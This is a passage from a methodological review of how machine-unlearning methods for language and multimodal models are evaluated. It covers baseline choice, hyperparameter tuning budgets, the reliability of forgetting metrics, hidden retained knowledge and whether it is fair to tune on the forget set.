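The first two rows take little work to add on benchmarks that supply both models, and they can change how readers interpret a whole table of results. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. Its overall score averages forgetting, utility and resistance to attempts to recover the knowledge. The untouched model scored 0.622. Three of the ten unlearning methods scored lower, including one at 0.617 that would look respectable without that reference. The retain-only model scored 0.638, and three methods beat it, although it is supposed to be the ideal. The model that learned the material and the one that never did differ by only 0.016, so gaps of that size between methods are weak evidence about forgetting.

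Models tend to lose old material as they learn, so further training on the retain set with no forgetting term is a useful control. A method that cannot beat this control has gained nothing from its forgetting term. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this control as a baseline, with one pass through the retain set.

Researchers disagree more about using refusals and filters as baselines. Dorna and colleagues include two baselines that train a model to answer "I don't know", but they leave out prompting methods, which intercept sensitive questions without changing the weights, because these become impractical as deletion requests accumulate. That is a good reason for a company with thousands of privacy requests, but a weaker one for hazardous biology, where the list of forbidden subjects is fairly stable. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) makes a sensible compromise.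 It tests four methods that leave the weights unchanged and, when comparing computing requirements, lists them separately from methods that edit the model.

Data filtering is the hardest baseline to include. On TOFU and MUSE, the retain-only model already amounts to filtering on a small scale, but WMDP has no such model. Omitting this baseline doesn't bias a comparison between two unlearning methods, but it means that a developer who has not yet trained a model can't use the paper to decide whether to filter the data or unlearn later.

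### GEMMU and the shared learning rate

The clearest evidence that settings can decide a comparison comes from GEMMU, a benchmark for multimodal models that appeared in October 2026. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. They ran two of them, RMU and KL Min, under identical settings on LLaVA-1.5-7B. KL Min combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's answers on the retain set. The score was the model's average performance on retain questions minus its average on forget questions, all held out from training.

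At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. Both experiments treated the methods identically, so a paper could have reported either one as a fair comparison.

Chew and colleagues then checked how eight earlier multimodal benchmarks had chosen settings, using the released code where a paper gave no details. Five had used one setting for every method, two had tuned each method separately, and one did not say. (Their introduction cites one of the two, PEBench, as an example of shared settings, so the count may be off by one.)

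For their own ranking, they tuned each method separately. They tried four learning rates for each of the eight methods that train the model, and varied one further setting for NPO, RMU and SCRUB. SCRUB pushes a model away from its former answers on the forget set. They tried four pruning levels for MANU, which deletes selected neurons instead of training. They refer to GradDiff as GADiff. IDK trains the model to say it does not know.

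| Method | Chosen rate, LLaVA | Rank, LLaVA | Chosen rate, Qwen | Rank, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | 0.00005 (highest tried) | 1 | 0.00001 (highest tried) | 2 |
| IDK | 0.0002 (highest tried) | 2 | 0.0002 (highest tried) | 3 |
| KL Min | 0.00005 (highest tried) | 3 | 0.00002 (highest tried) | 7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0001 (highest tried) | 4 | 0.0001 (highest tried) | 1 |
| RMU | 0.00005 (highest tried) | 5 | 0.00005 (highest tried) | 4 |
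| MANU | none | 6 | none | 5 |
| LLMU | 0.00005 | 7 | 0.00002 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000001 (lowest tried) | 8 | 0.000002 | 8 |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 9 | 0.00001 (highest tried) | 9 |

GADiff, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. MANU came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen3-VL-8B, although its inventors had reported that it beat GADiff on an earlier benchmark. Tuning may explain part of the reversal, but the data and scoring also changed.

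On LLaVA, the chosen learning rates range from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for IDK, a factor of 200, so no single value could suit both methods. In one test of IDK on Qwen, only the highest of four learning rates worked. The other three left the model's knowledge of the forget-set fruits essentially intact after eight passes through the data, and a paper that used any one of them would have reported that IDK fails.

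GEMMU's table of settings shows that in 12 of its 16 searches, the best learning rate was at the edge of the range tested, usually the top, so a better value may lie outside it. The result for KL Min on Qwen is the most doubtful. KL Min removed only 2.4% of the model's performance on image questions about the forget set and 3.1% on text questions, and it came seventh. But its range on Qwen stopped at 0.00002, below the learning rate that worked on LLaVA, so its low rank may be due more to the range than to the method.

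The ranking also depends on what each method does with the retain set. On LLaVA, GADiff's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about retained subjects fell from 72.3% to 48.5%, but its average score over all six retain tests rose from 56.8 to 62.6, presumably because it trained on retain-set answers and got better at producing them. NPO came last on both models, and Chew and colleagues describe it without a retain term. Most text-only papers add one, so this result may not apply to the version they use. All the runs used a single seed.

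Chew and colleagues suspect that multimodal unlearning is more sensitive to settings than text-only unlearning, where shared settings are common. But text-only unlearning can also be sensitive to them. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), GradDiff's forgetting term needed a weight of 0.01 on the MUSE benchmark's books and 1 on its news articles.

### Do equal trials mean equal effort?

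One remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues report giving each of eight methods 27 trials on TOFU, because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. They chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of its forgetting and utility scores. The ranges in their appendix give 27 combinations for five methods, 24 for SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and 20 each for GradDiff and one of the refusal baselines. These differences are small, and the budget is much more even than in most papers.

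Giving every method the same number of trials would not tune them equally thoroughly, because methods with more settings could try fewer values of each. GradDiff has two settings to tune, so 20 trials cover every combination of five learning rates and four weights for the retain term. NPO has three settings, so 27 trials cover only three values of each. Researchers could instead test the same number of values per setting, as Chen and colleagues largely did, but then methods with more settings get more trials. Their ten methods got between 3 and 27 combinations each, 150 in all.

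More trials help a method even if it is no better than its rival. Suppose that a method's score varies across settings like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best score after $n$ trials is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_3 \approx 0.85,\quad e_9 \approx 1.49,\quad e_{27} \approx 2.00.$$

If two methods are equally good, the best of 27 trials of one would beat the best of three trials of the other by about 1.15 standard deviations on average. Real settings are not independent draws, so the exact gap will differ, but the method with more trials still has an advantage. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, that advantage went to the newer method, MIP-Editor, which had 27 combinations and tied for first place with GradDiff, which had nine.

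The same arithmetic applies to methods that researchers add on top of a baseline. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* chose settings for five existing methods, then added its own component to each and tried that component at five strengths. Each combined method therefore had five extra chances to score well. A fair control would give each baseline five more trials too.

Trial counts leave out the work of choosing what to try. *LACUNA* (2026) found SimNPO fairly straightforward to tune, but AlphaEdit, a model-editing method, needed extensive work on the size of the edits, the number of steps, the layers to change and the data used to protect other knowledge. A fixed budget of 27 trials would probably have made AlphaEdit look worse than it is. A method's inventors have usually done this exploratory work before the official search starts, so the range they search is already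 centred on good values.

The range of values searched matters as much as the number of values tried. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* searches the same four learning rates for its baselines, "for a fair comparison", with the highest five times the lowest. That range is too narrow to cover a spread like GEMMU's factor of 200. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries 12 combinations of settings for NPO and 21 for RMU, but it runs no separate search for gradient ascent because that method has no settings beyond the training schedule. The schedule includes the learning rate, which may be the setting that gradient ascent most needs tuned.

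A comparison can also be unfair to a baseline if it is tuned for one score and ranked by another. Dorna and colleagues left privacy scores out of tuning because those require a retain-only model, which a real developer would not have. They then included privacy when they ranked the tuned models, and GradDiff came last with 0.009. When privacy was excluded, GradDiff came first among the same models with 0.87. Tuning had favoured settings that made models forget as much as possible, which the final ranking penalised. How GradDiff would have done if tuned for the final score is unknown.

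### Limited compute and shared settings

Researchers have reasonable grounds for comparing methods at shared settings. Tuning takes computing time that small teams may not have, while shared settings make a comparison quick, open and easy to repeat. They also limit how much inventors can tune their own method. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) argues that much of the computation in unlearning goes to repeated tuning rather than to the methods themselves, that settings that work on one model or dataset often fail on another, and that late trials take nearly as much computation as early ones but add little.

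If a user can do only a fixed amount of training, a comparison should hold that amount constant. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* matches the number of steps and the batch size (the number of examples per step) across baselines for this reason. It also matches the scale of the learning rate, but a run at 0.00005 takes as long as a run at 0.00001, so forcing both methods to use the same value only avoids the search for each method's best value.

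If good settings for one model are often bad for another, a baseline run on a new model with its original paper's defaults is probably badly tuned. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* ran into a similar problem. It used the same settings for most of its eleven methods, but stopped gradient ascent and one other method after 1 to 2.5 passes through the data, because the full ten would have made the models collapse.

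Computing time is also a weaker excuse for not tuning baselines on small models. Dorna and colleagues report that a run on their one-billion-parameter TOFU model takes 15 minutes. Their search ranges contain 199 combinations across eight methods, which would take about 50 hours on one graphics processor at that speed. Larger models take far longer, and a staged search can help with them. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tuned each method's special settings in runs of one pass through the data, then chose the learning rate in full-length runs. It assumed that good settings carry over between benchmarks, except for methods known to need much lower learning rates on the new benchmark.

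A team that can't use either approach can still run every method at two or three learning rates and publish all the results. In GEMMU's comparison of RMU and KL Min, a second learning rate was enough to expose the problem. If the team tests only one learning rate, its result supports a claim about that setting but doesn't show that one method is better than the other. That claim may still interest a user who plans to run a method once with default values.

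### A count of weak baselines in another field

No one seems to have counted how often unlearning papers use weak baselines. The closest precedent is a review of research on partial differential equations, which describe things like the flow of air and water. Researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster than standard numerical methods do, and *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews whether the comparisons with those methods were fair.

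They looked for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with a standard method. They searched the publication lists of 258 authors and the articles citing two key papers, examined 358 candidates, and kept 82. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, 4 reported doing worse, and 2 had similar or mixed results. For each of the 76 they assessed one main result, normally the number in the abstract, against two rules:

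- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- Compare with an efficient numerical method for that equation.

The first rule is needed because a standard solver can also run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Without the rule, one method could appear many times faster than another even if both were the same solver run at different accuracies.

McGreivy and Hakim found that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 had strong baselines, and two were doubtful. They gave articles the benefit of the doubt. Of the 60, 25 broke the rule on efficient methods, so the other 35 failed only because they compared methods at unequal accuracy. Articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

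They also reran ten results with stronger baselines, and the standard method beat the neural network in seven of them. One well-known claimed speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold, and another became a tenfold slowdown. They mainly picked highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

Judging which solver counts as efficient takes expertise, and two reviewers can be wrong. McGreivy and Hakim therefore emailed every article's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 articles, including six replies that disagreed with their assessments, and changed six of their 76 assessments. Anyone who grades unlearning papers could do the same with little effort.

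The 79% figure is not evidence about unlearning, but the same rules apply if equal utility replaces equal accuracy. A fair test compares forgetting among models that have kept about the same utility. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* does something like this for some of its baselines, selecting checkpoints under a limit on lost utility.

The rule about efficient methods is harder to apply in unlearning research. Numerical analysts have spent decades working out which solvers suit which equations, and unlearning researchers have no comparable knowledge of their own methods. For now, a well-tuned GradDiff is a plausible minimum baseline. It finished at or near the top in both multimodal comparisons, but in OpenUnlearning's text-only tests it came first or last depending on whether the score included privacy.

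## Do the metrics show whether knowledge was removed?

Most unlearning metrics measure a model's output, but a model may retain knowledge that doesn't appear there. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, give an example from WMDP's biology questions. A model unlearned with NPO answered English questions with meaningless characters, but revealed the same knowledge when they translated the material into Spanish. Testing only in English would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was removed.

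*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) looked for hidden knowledge on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP by training small decoders to reconstruct forget-set answers from each layer's activations, then testing them on held-out answers. It found that current methods mostly stop the knowledge from reaching the output but leave it in the activations. A decoder can also get answers right by guessing, so its score is most informative when compared with its score on a model trained only on the retain data.

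For the measurement domain, a reviewer therefore has to work out whether a metric can tell a silent model from an ignorant one.

### What each metric computes

Answer accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. On multiple-choice tests, the scoring program usually counts the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of any answer the model writes.

Many papers score written answers with ROUGE-L recall, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Wrong answers can score high on this metric. For example, one 14-word reference answer in TOFU says that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. A model that wrote the same sentence with "baker" and "nurse" would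 match 11 of the 14 words and score 0.79, even though both facts would be wrong.

Overlap scores can also penalise good refusals. *REDaCT* (2026) examined a variant of TOFU for reasoning models and found that a refusal that repeated the author's name scored 0.20 to 0.40 on ROUGE-L and about 0.75 on cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, although it contained nothing from the forget set. In four cases the reference answer was a refusal, so a model that refused correctly appeared to have leaked everything.

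Other metrics use the model's probabilities and need no written answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens (words or pieces of words), Maini and colleagues compute

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

which is the average probability per token, in the geometric sense. A ten-token answer with a total probability of 0.001 scores about 0.5. This covers one wording only, and training may have inflated the probability of that exact wording. The truth ratio therefore uses a reworded correct answer $\tilde a$ and compares it with $n$ wrong answers $\hat a_i$:

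$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Dorna and colleagues redefine the ratio so that a higher value means more knowledge. When the correct answer is compared with a single wrong one, their version equals $1/(1+R)$. It is near 1 for a model that assigns the correct answer a much higher probability and 0.5 for a model that assigns both answers the same probability.

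Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model needs as a prompt before it completes the rest word for word. If $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that is enough, then

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{|a|}.$$

A model that can finish a 20-token answer from its first five tokens scores 0.75. Exact memorization, a related measure, is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the correct earlier tokens.

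Membership inference tests whether an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data, so it measures privacy rather than knowledge removal. Models tend to be more confident about text they trained on, so an attack compares the model's confidence on forget-set texts with its confidence on similar unseen texts. An attack that does no better than chance suggests privacy. But unlearning can also push confidence unnaturally low, which makes the forgotten texts detectable again. The two groups of texts also rarely match perfectly, so benchmarks such as MUSE use the retain-only model's result as the target rather than chance.

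### How forget quality can mislead

TOFU's forget quality, the p-value from comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retain-only model's, depends on the size of the forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation,

$$\text{forget quality} \approx 2\exp\left(-n D^2\right),$$

where $n$ is now the number of forget-set questions and $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose $D$ is 0.15. On TOFU's smallest task, with 40 questions, forget quality is about 0.8, far above the usual 0.05 threshold. On the largest task, with 400 questions, the same gap gives about 0.0002, a clear failure. A pass on a small forget set may therefore mean only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference.

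The score also depends on the reference answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so 0 is the best possible score. The score improved from -20.73 to -5.03, although the model still reproduced forget-set answers word for word. When they replaced the reworded reference answers with the original ones, the score fell to -31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions can't yield a p-value as small as $10^{-31}$, so they may be natural logarithms.) In either base, -5.03 corresponds to a p-value below the 0.05 threshold, so the model still failed the test despite the misleading improvement.

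Cho and colleagues propose a metric called FADE that needs no fixed answers. It samples 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retain-only model, then measures how much less probable each model's answers are under the other. By this measure, many methods left the model farther from the retain-only model than it was before unlearning. But FADE counts any difference in output, so it would presumably penalise a refusal where the retain-only model would guess. That suits a reader who wants the two models to be indistinguishable, but a safety team might prefer the refusal.

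### OpenUnlearning's test of 12 metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics to find out which are reliable. They trained 30 models with the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 without. The first 30 learned the facts as the original questions and answers, as paraphrases, or as biographies. The other 30 learned the retain set alone, with wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or with biographies of real celebrities. Each of these six variants had ten versions, from five learning rates and two checkpoints.

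Faithfulness here is a metric's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to a randomly chosen model without it. A metric that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Next they tested robustness on roughly 400 unlearned models from eight methods. They discarded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and, for each metric, models that had not forgotten enough by that metric. They then changed the remaining models in two ways:

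- Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely, here with 4 bits per number. It adds no information, so if a knowledge score rises afterwards, the earlier score was too low. The robustness score is the value before quantization divided by the value after, capped at 1.
- Relearning briefly trains the model on the forget set again. Any model will learn something from this, so the robustness score is the retain-only model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain, capped at 1. A low value means that the unlearned model picked the facts up suspiciously fast.

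The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is itself the harmonic mean of the two parts.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
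| Probability of original answer | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

ROUGE's faithfulness of 0.79 means that it ranks about one in five pairs of models in the wrong order. Membership inference separates the two groups well but is fragile. Its quantization score of 0.48 means that its estimate of the remaining knowledge roughly doubled when the weights became less precise. Extraction strength scored best overall, which agrees with an earlier comparison of four metrics, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*. That paper concluded that common metrics tend to reflect surface behaviour more than retained knowledge.

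None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had been through unlearning. A metric can separate models that learned a fact from models that never did, yet still miss a model that retains the fact but doesn't reveal it in its outputs. The robustness tests address this hidden knowledge, but each metric was tested on the models that had forgotten according to that metric. Because these sets of models differed, the robustness scores are not strictly comparable.

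All the models also came from one base model with one billion parameters, and all the facts came from TOFU. Chen and colleagues ranked 13 metrics using a seven-billion-parameter multimodal model and a different benchmark, MLLMU, and got a different order. BLEU, another word-overlap measure, came first with 0.950, and ROUGE-L was second with 0.921. The truth ratio's faithfulness was 0.81 instead of 0.95, and the simplest membership attack scored 0.988 under quantization instead of 0.48. Extraction strength was not among the 13. Because the model, the data and the type of input all changed at once, it is unclear why the order differed. But OpenUnlearning's ranking alone isn't enough to justify the choice of metric in a paper on a new kind of model.

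### One answer or many

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample, so less probable answers sometimes appear. If each sampled answer has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, greedy decoding will probably never show it, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers will.

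Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had succeeded. With sampling, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual leak rates were probably lower, because an upper bound is deliberately cautious. On TOFU, the greedy scores for gradient ascent and GradDiff were close to the average sampled scores, so greedy decoding described the typical answer fairly well. But the sampled answers varied a lot, and greedy decoding missed the exceptional ones.

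Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a metric, the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \dots, S_k)\right]$$

On TOFU, $S$ is 1 if a separate language model judges that an answer implies the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The results for up to 128 samples were estimated from 200 answers drawn per question.

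| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retain-only | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But with 128 samples, the retain-only model's score also rises steeply, to 0.622, although it never learned about the authors the other models were meant to forget. With that many attempts, lucky guesses and generous scoring are enough to make most of the answers appear leaked. In an example from MUSE, the retain-only model was asked for the number of a new bus route replacing route 666, and it gave the correct number, 669, in the most revealing of 64 samples. The amount by which an unlearned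 model's score exceeds the retain-only model's is better evidence of surviving knowledge. For NPO, this excess grows from 0.04 with one sample to 0.12 with 128, and for GradDiff, from 0.09 to 0.21.

BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, stays below the retain-only model throughout, so this test provides no evidence that it kept the facts. RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, falls far below the retain-only model. That would be desirable for hazardous knowledge, but it overshoots if the goal is to match the retain-only model. RULE also uses a metric of this kind during training to find leaking answers, so some of its advantage may not appear on other metrics.

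Liao and colleagues chose greedy decoding for their case studies to avoid "low-probability events". This is reasonable for showing typical behaviour, but a service that answers millions of questions will produce such events every day. The choice may matter less for ranking methods than for showing that a fact is gone, since Reisizadeh and colleagues found that methods mostly kept the same order under greedy decoding and sampling.

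### Scorers and code that hide the signal

Even a suitable metric fails if the experiment around it is broken. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, propose an audit called VGUA, with three checks to pass before anyone interprets a score:

- Conditioning: the original model must have learned the forget set. Its forget-set accuracy has to be at least 15 percentage points above the retain-only model's, with retain-set accuracy within 3 points and no duplicate questions across the two sets.
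- Measurement: the scorer must separate right answers from wrong ones.
- Execution: the training code must do what the researchers intended.

Each check exposed a problem when applied to vision-language models. MLLMU-Bench failed the conditioning check because the original model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retain-only model 6.2%. With 100 questions, differences between methods within that range are about as large as the sampling error. Chen and colleagues ran their metric test on data from the same benchmark. They trained their models differently, so the failure may not apply to those models, but weak learning could help explain why their two accuracy metrics had a faithfulness of only 0.60 and 0.63.

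The worst scoring rule counted an answer as correct if the right option letter appeared anywhere in it, even when the prompt had not listed the options. A model with no training on the questions scored 0.87 under this rule, and still scored 0.84 when Khan and colleagues changed the answer key to a wrong letter. On properly trained models, the rule reduced the gap between the original and retain-only models from 0.18 to 0.04 on one benchmark and to -0.01 on the other. A researcher using this rule would have concluded that the models had never learned the material.

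Word overlap also understated the difference between a model that had learned the data and one that had not. Khan and colleagues trained one model to memorise biographies and compared it with another that had not seen them. The first model scored 0.622 and the second 0.000 when the measure was whether the answer named the right person. The gap shrank to 0.452 against 0.276 when the measure was word overlap, because biographies share so much phrasing.

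The execution check put suspected bugs into working code one at a time and measured how much the model learned about the forget set beyond any general improvement. The gain was 0.31 with the correct code, 0.02 when the model trained for a single pass, and -0.04 when the loss was computed over the question and image as well as the answer. Two other suspected bugs were harmless. Neither of the harmful bugs produced an error message. Readers can't detect such faults from a results table, but they can check whether a paper reports accuracy before unlearning for both the original and the retain-only model.

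### When lower accuracy stops meaning better removal

After these corrections, Khan and colleagues compared 234 unlearned models from six methods and three learning rates. The retain-only models still answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly, because other knowledge was enough to work out many answers. A method that aims to match them should therefore stop at about that level. To measure how close each model came, Khan and colleagues added up its distances from the retain-only model in forget accuracy (FA) and retain accuracy (RA):

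$$D = |FA - FA^*| + |RA - RA^*|$$

The stars mark the retain-only model's scores. In one setting these were 0.81 and 0.96, while the original model scored 0.99 and 0.95, so the original model's $D$ was 0.19. Suppose that one unlearned model scores 0.85 and 0.93 and another scores 0.30 and 0.35. The second has a much lower forget accuracy, but its $D$ is 1.12, against 0.07 for the first, which puts it much farther from the goal than the original model was before any unlearning.

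This happened in experiments by Khan and colleagues, who call a model healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70 and collapsed if it is lower. Among the 170 healthy models, lower forget accuracy generally went with a smaller $D$. Among the 64 collapsed models, it went with a larger $D$, with correlations between -0.88 and -0.99, because the updates that destroyed the forget-set answers had also destroyed everything else. On LLaVA, a method that trains the model on wrong answers had the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, but at the highest rate its scores were the farthest from the retain-only scores. Part of this pattern arises because $D$ includes forget accuracy, but lower forget accuracy also went with larger differences in activations and output probabilities, which are not part of $D$.

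Unlearning brought most of the 170 healthy models closer to the retain-only model in accuracy scores but not in internal workings. Accuracy scores moved closer to the retain-only model's in 132 of them. In 159, the activations (the numbers computed inside the network) moved farther from those of the retain-only model, which had never learned the material.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that 159 models still held the knowledge. Any large edit tends to increase activation distance, and Khan and colleagues trained only one retain-only model per setting, so it is unclear how much two such models would normally differ on this measure. A more direct test gave mixed results. They retrained LLaVA on questions with the answer options in several orders, so that it learned the content of the right option and not just its position. They then applied unlearning and reordered the options of the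 questions that the models now got wrong. On one benchmark, the unlearned models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retain-only model, which suggests that some knowledge survived. On the other benchmark, the figures were 9% and 7%. With standard training, they found no sign of hidden knowledge.

Membership inference didn't resolve this, because its score had no reliable relation to $D$. In one setting, the attack distinguished the forget set better in the retain-only model (0.19) than in the original model that had trained on it (0.01). Treating lower scores as evidence of better forgetting would therefore have ranked the original model above the retain-only model.

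These models all belong to the LLaVA family, the questions were all multiple-choice, and each forget set had 100 questions, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. But overshooting can occur wherever a retain-only model would answer some forget questions correctly.

### What one score can support

A low forget-set score is compatible with several very different situations, and a reviewer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

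| What may have happened | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the material well | Scores before unlearning, next to the retain-only model's |
| The model holds the knowledge but does not show it | Sampled answers, reworded or translated questions, recovery tests |
| Unlearning damaged the whole model | Retain-set accuracy and the fluency of its answers |
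| The scorer or the code is faulty | Known right and wrong answers; a check that training had its intended effect |
| The knowledge is gone | Results close to the retain-only model's on all of these tests |

Researchers still need this evidence when they combine several scores into one number. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, gradient ascent had the highest robustness score, 0.881, but its utility was only 0.066. The model probably resisted attempts to recover the knowledge because it could no longer answer much of anything. How researchers combine the scores can also change which method ranks first, as it did with GradDiff in OpenUnlearning.

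The risk-of-bias grade should therefore depend on the paper's claim. Suppose a paper reports that method A lowers multiple-choice accuracy more than method B at equal utility. If the scorer is sound, a claim about the answers the models give could be at low risk of measurement bias. But if the abstract says that A removes the knowledge, that claim is at high risk, because the test can't distinguish removal from suppression.

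Unlearning is hardest to judge on WMDP, because the benchmark has no model trained only on the retained data to show where unlearning should stop. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, about the level of guessing, however many answers they sampled. By accuracy alone, this was nearly perfect unlearning. But when they added a fifth option saying that the model didn't know the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. When they asked for written answers, it produced gibberish, which received a leakage score of zero.

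## Is tuning on the test set a fault when the test set is what must be forgotten?

Even a sound metric gives an optimistic score if researchers use it on the same data to choose their settings and to report the result. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold out some data for the final evaluation. Unlearning researchers disagree about whether they need this safeguard, because they often test forgetting on the data they have to remove.

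### Why researchers keep test data apart

Researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training data, compare settings on the validation data, and use the test data once, for the score they publish. Training scores overestimate performance on new data because the model was fitted to those examples. The winning setting's validation score is also too high, because luck affects every score and the highest one tends to have benefited more from it.

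The effect of luck can be large on a small forget set. Suppose that 27 settings of a method all leave a model able to answer 30% of the questions anyone might ask about some forgotten authors. With 40 test questions, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{40}} \approx 0.07.$$

If the 27 scores were independent, the best would be about two standard errors too low, so the researchers would report roughly 16%. With 400 questions they would report about 25%. In practice all the settings are tested on the same questions, so their random errors are partly shared and the distortion would be smaller. Testing the chosen setting on new questions would remove the distortion.

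### The case for an exception

In ordinary machine learning, the test set stands in for unseen future inputs. On TOFU and MUSE, the developer knows exactly what the model must forget, so Dorna and colleagues consider it "permissible" to check the forget set repeatedly while refining the model. A company that has to delete 20 people's records would surely check those records before releasing the model, and try again if some remained.

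This is correct but incomplete. In the example above, the 40 questions gave an optimistic result because they were a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If the model had to forget only those 40 items, a low score on them would be accurate for the chosen model.

Dorna and colleagues rule out tuning with anything a real developer would lack, such as a retain-only model or unseen texts from exactly the same source as the forget set. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) set aside 15% of TOFU's evaluation data for validation and kept 85% for the final test, but its validation score included a metric that needs the retain-only model. The final test data wasn't used for tuning, but the settings may still be better than a developer could find. If every method gets the same help, this affects applicability more than bias.

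The case for an exception also depends on having a complete list of what to forget. Ren and colleagues point out that the benchmarks assume a fixed and clearly defined forget set. A person who asks a company to make its model forget them will not supply a list of questions.

### GEMMU's objection

Chew and colleagues argue that testing on the data used for unlearning violates the basic machine learning principle of evaluating on unseen data. Of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks they examined, five had no proper split between training and test data, and three had only a partial one. Two of those three, MMUBench and PEBench, split the forget set but not the retain set.

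GEMMU has five training images and ten test images per concept. The test images are different photographs of the same person or landmark, and their questions are reworded. In the example that Chew and colleagues present as representative, unlearning looked better on the training examples than on the test examples, with lower accuracy on the forget set and higher accuracy on the retain set. A model can apparently learn to fail on a few photographs of a tower while still recognising the tower in others.

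The gap was much smaller when the questions named the concept in text instead of showing an image. Chew and colleagues also concede that testing on the training data may be adequate for an exact string, such as a password or credit card number. They tuned every method and chose every checkpoint on the training examples because five images per concept were too few to divide further, though they recommend a validation set for larger benchmarks. Both teams therefore tune on data the model is meant to forget. In OpenUnlearning, the forgetting and utility scores used for tuning also count in the final ranking, whereas GEMMU ranks methods on examples that had no influence on the settings.

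Tuning on the training examples still has a drawback, because it favors settings that fit those examples most closely. This may partly explain why so many of GEMMU's learning-rate searches ended at the top of the range.

### Text, facts and domains

Asking what the researchers claim to have removed can settle most of the dispute. Researchers use benchmarks such as MUSE, TOFU and WMDP to support claims about exact text, facts and whole domains of knowledge, and some of these claims extend further beyond the test items than others.

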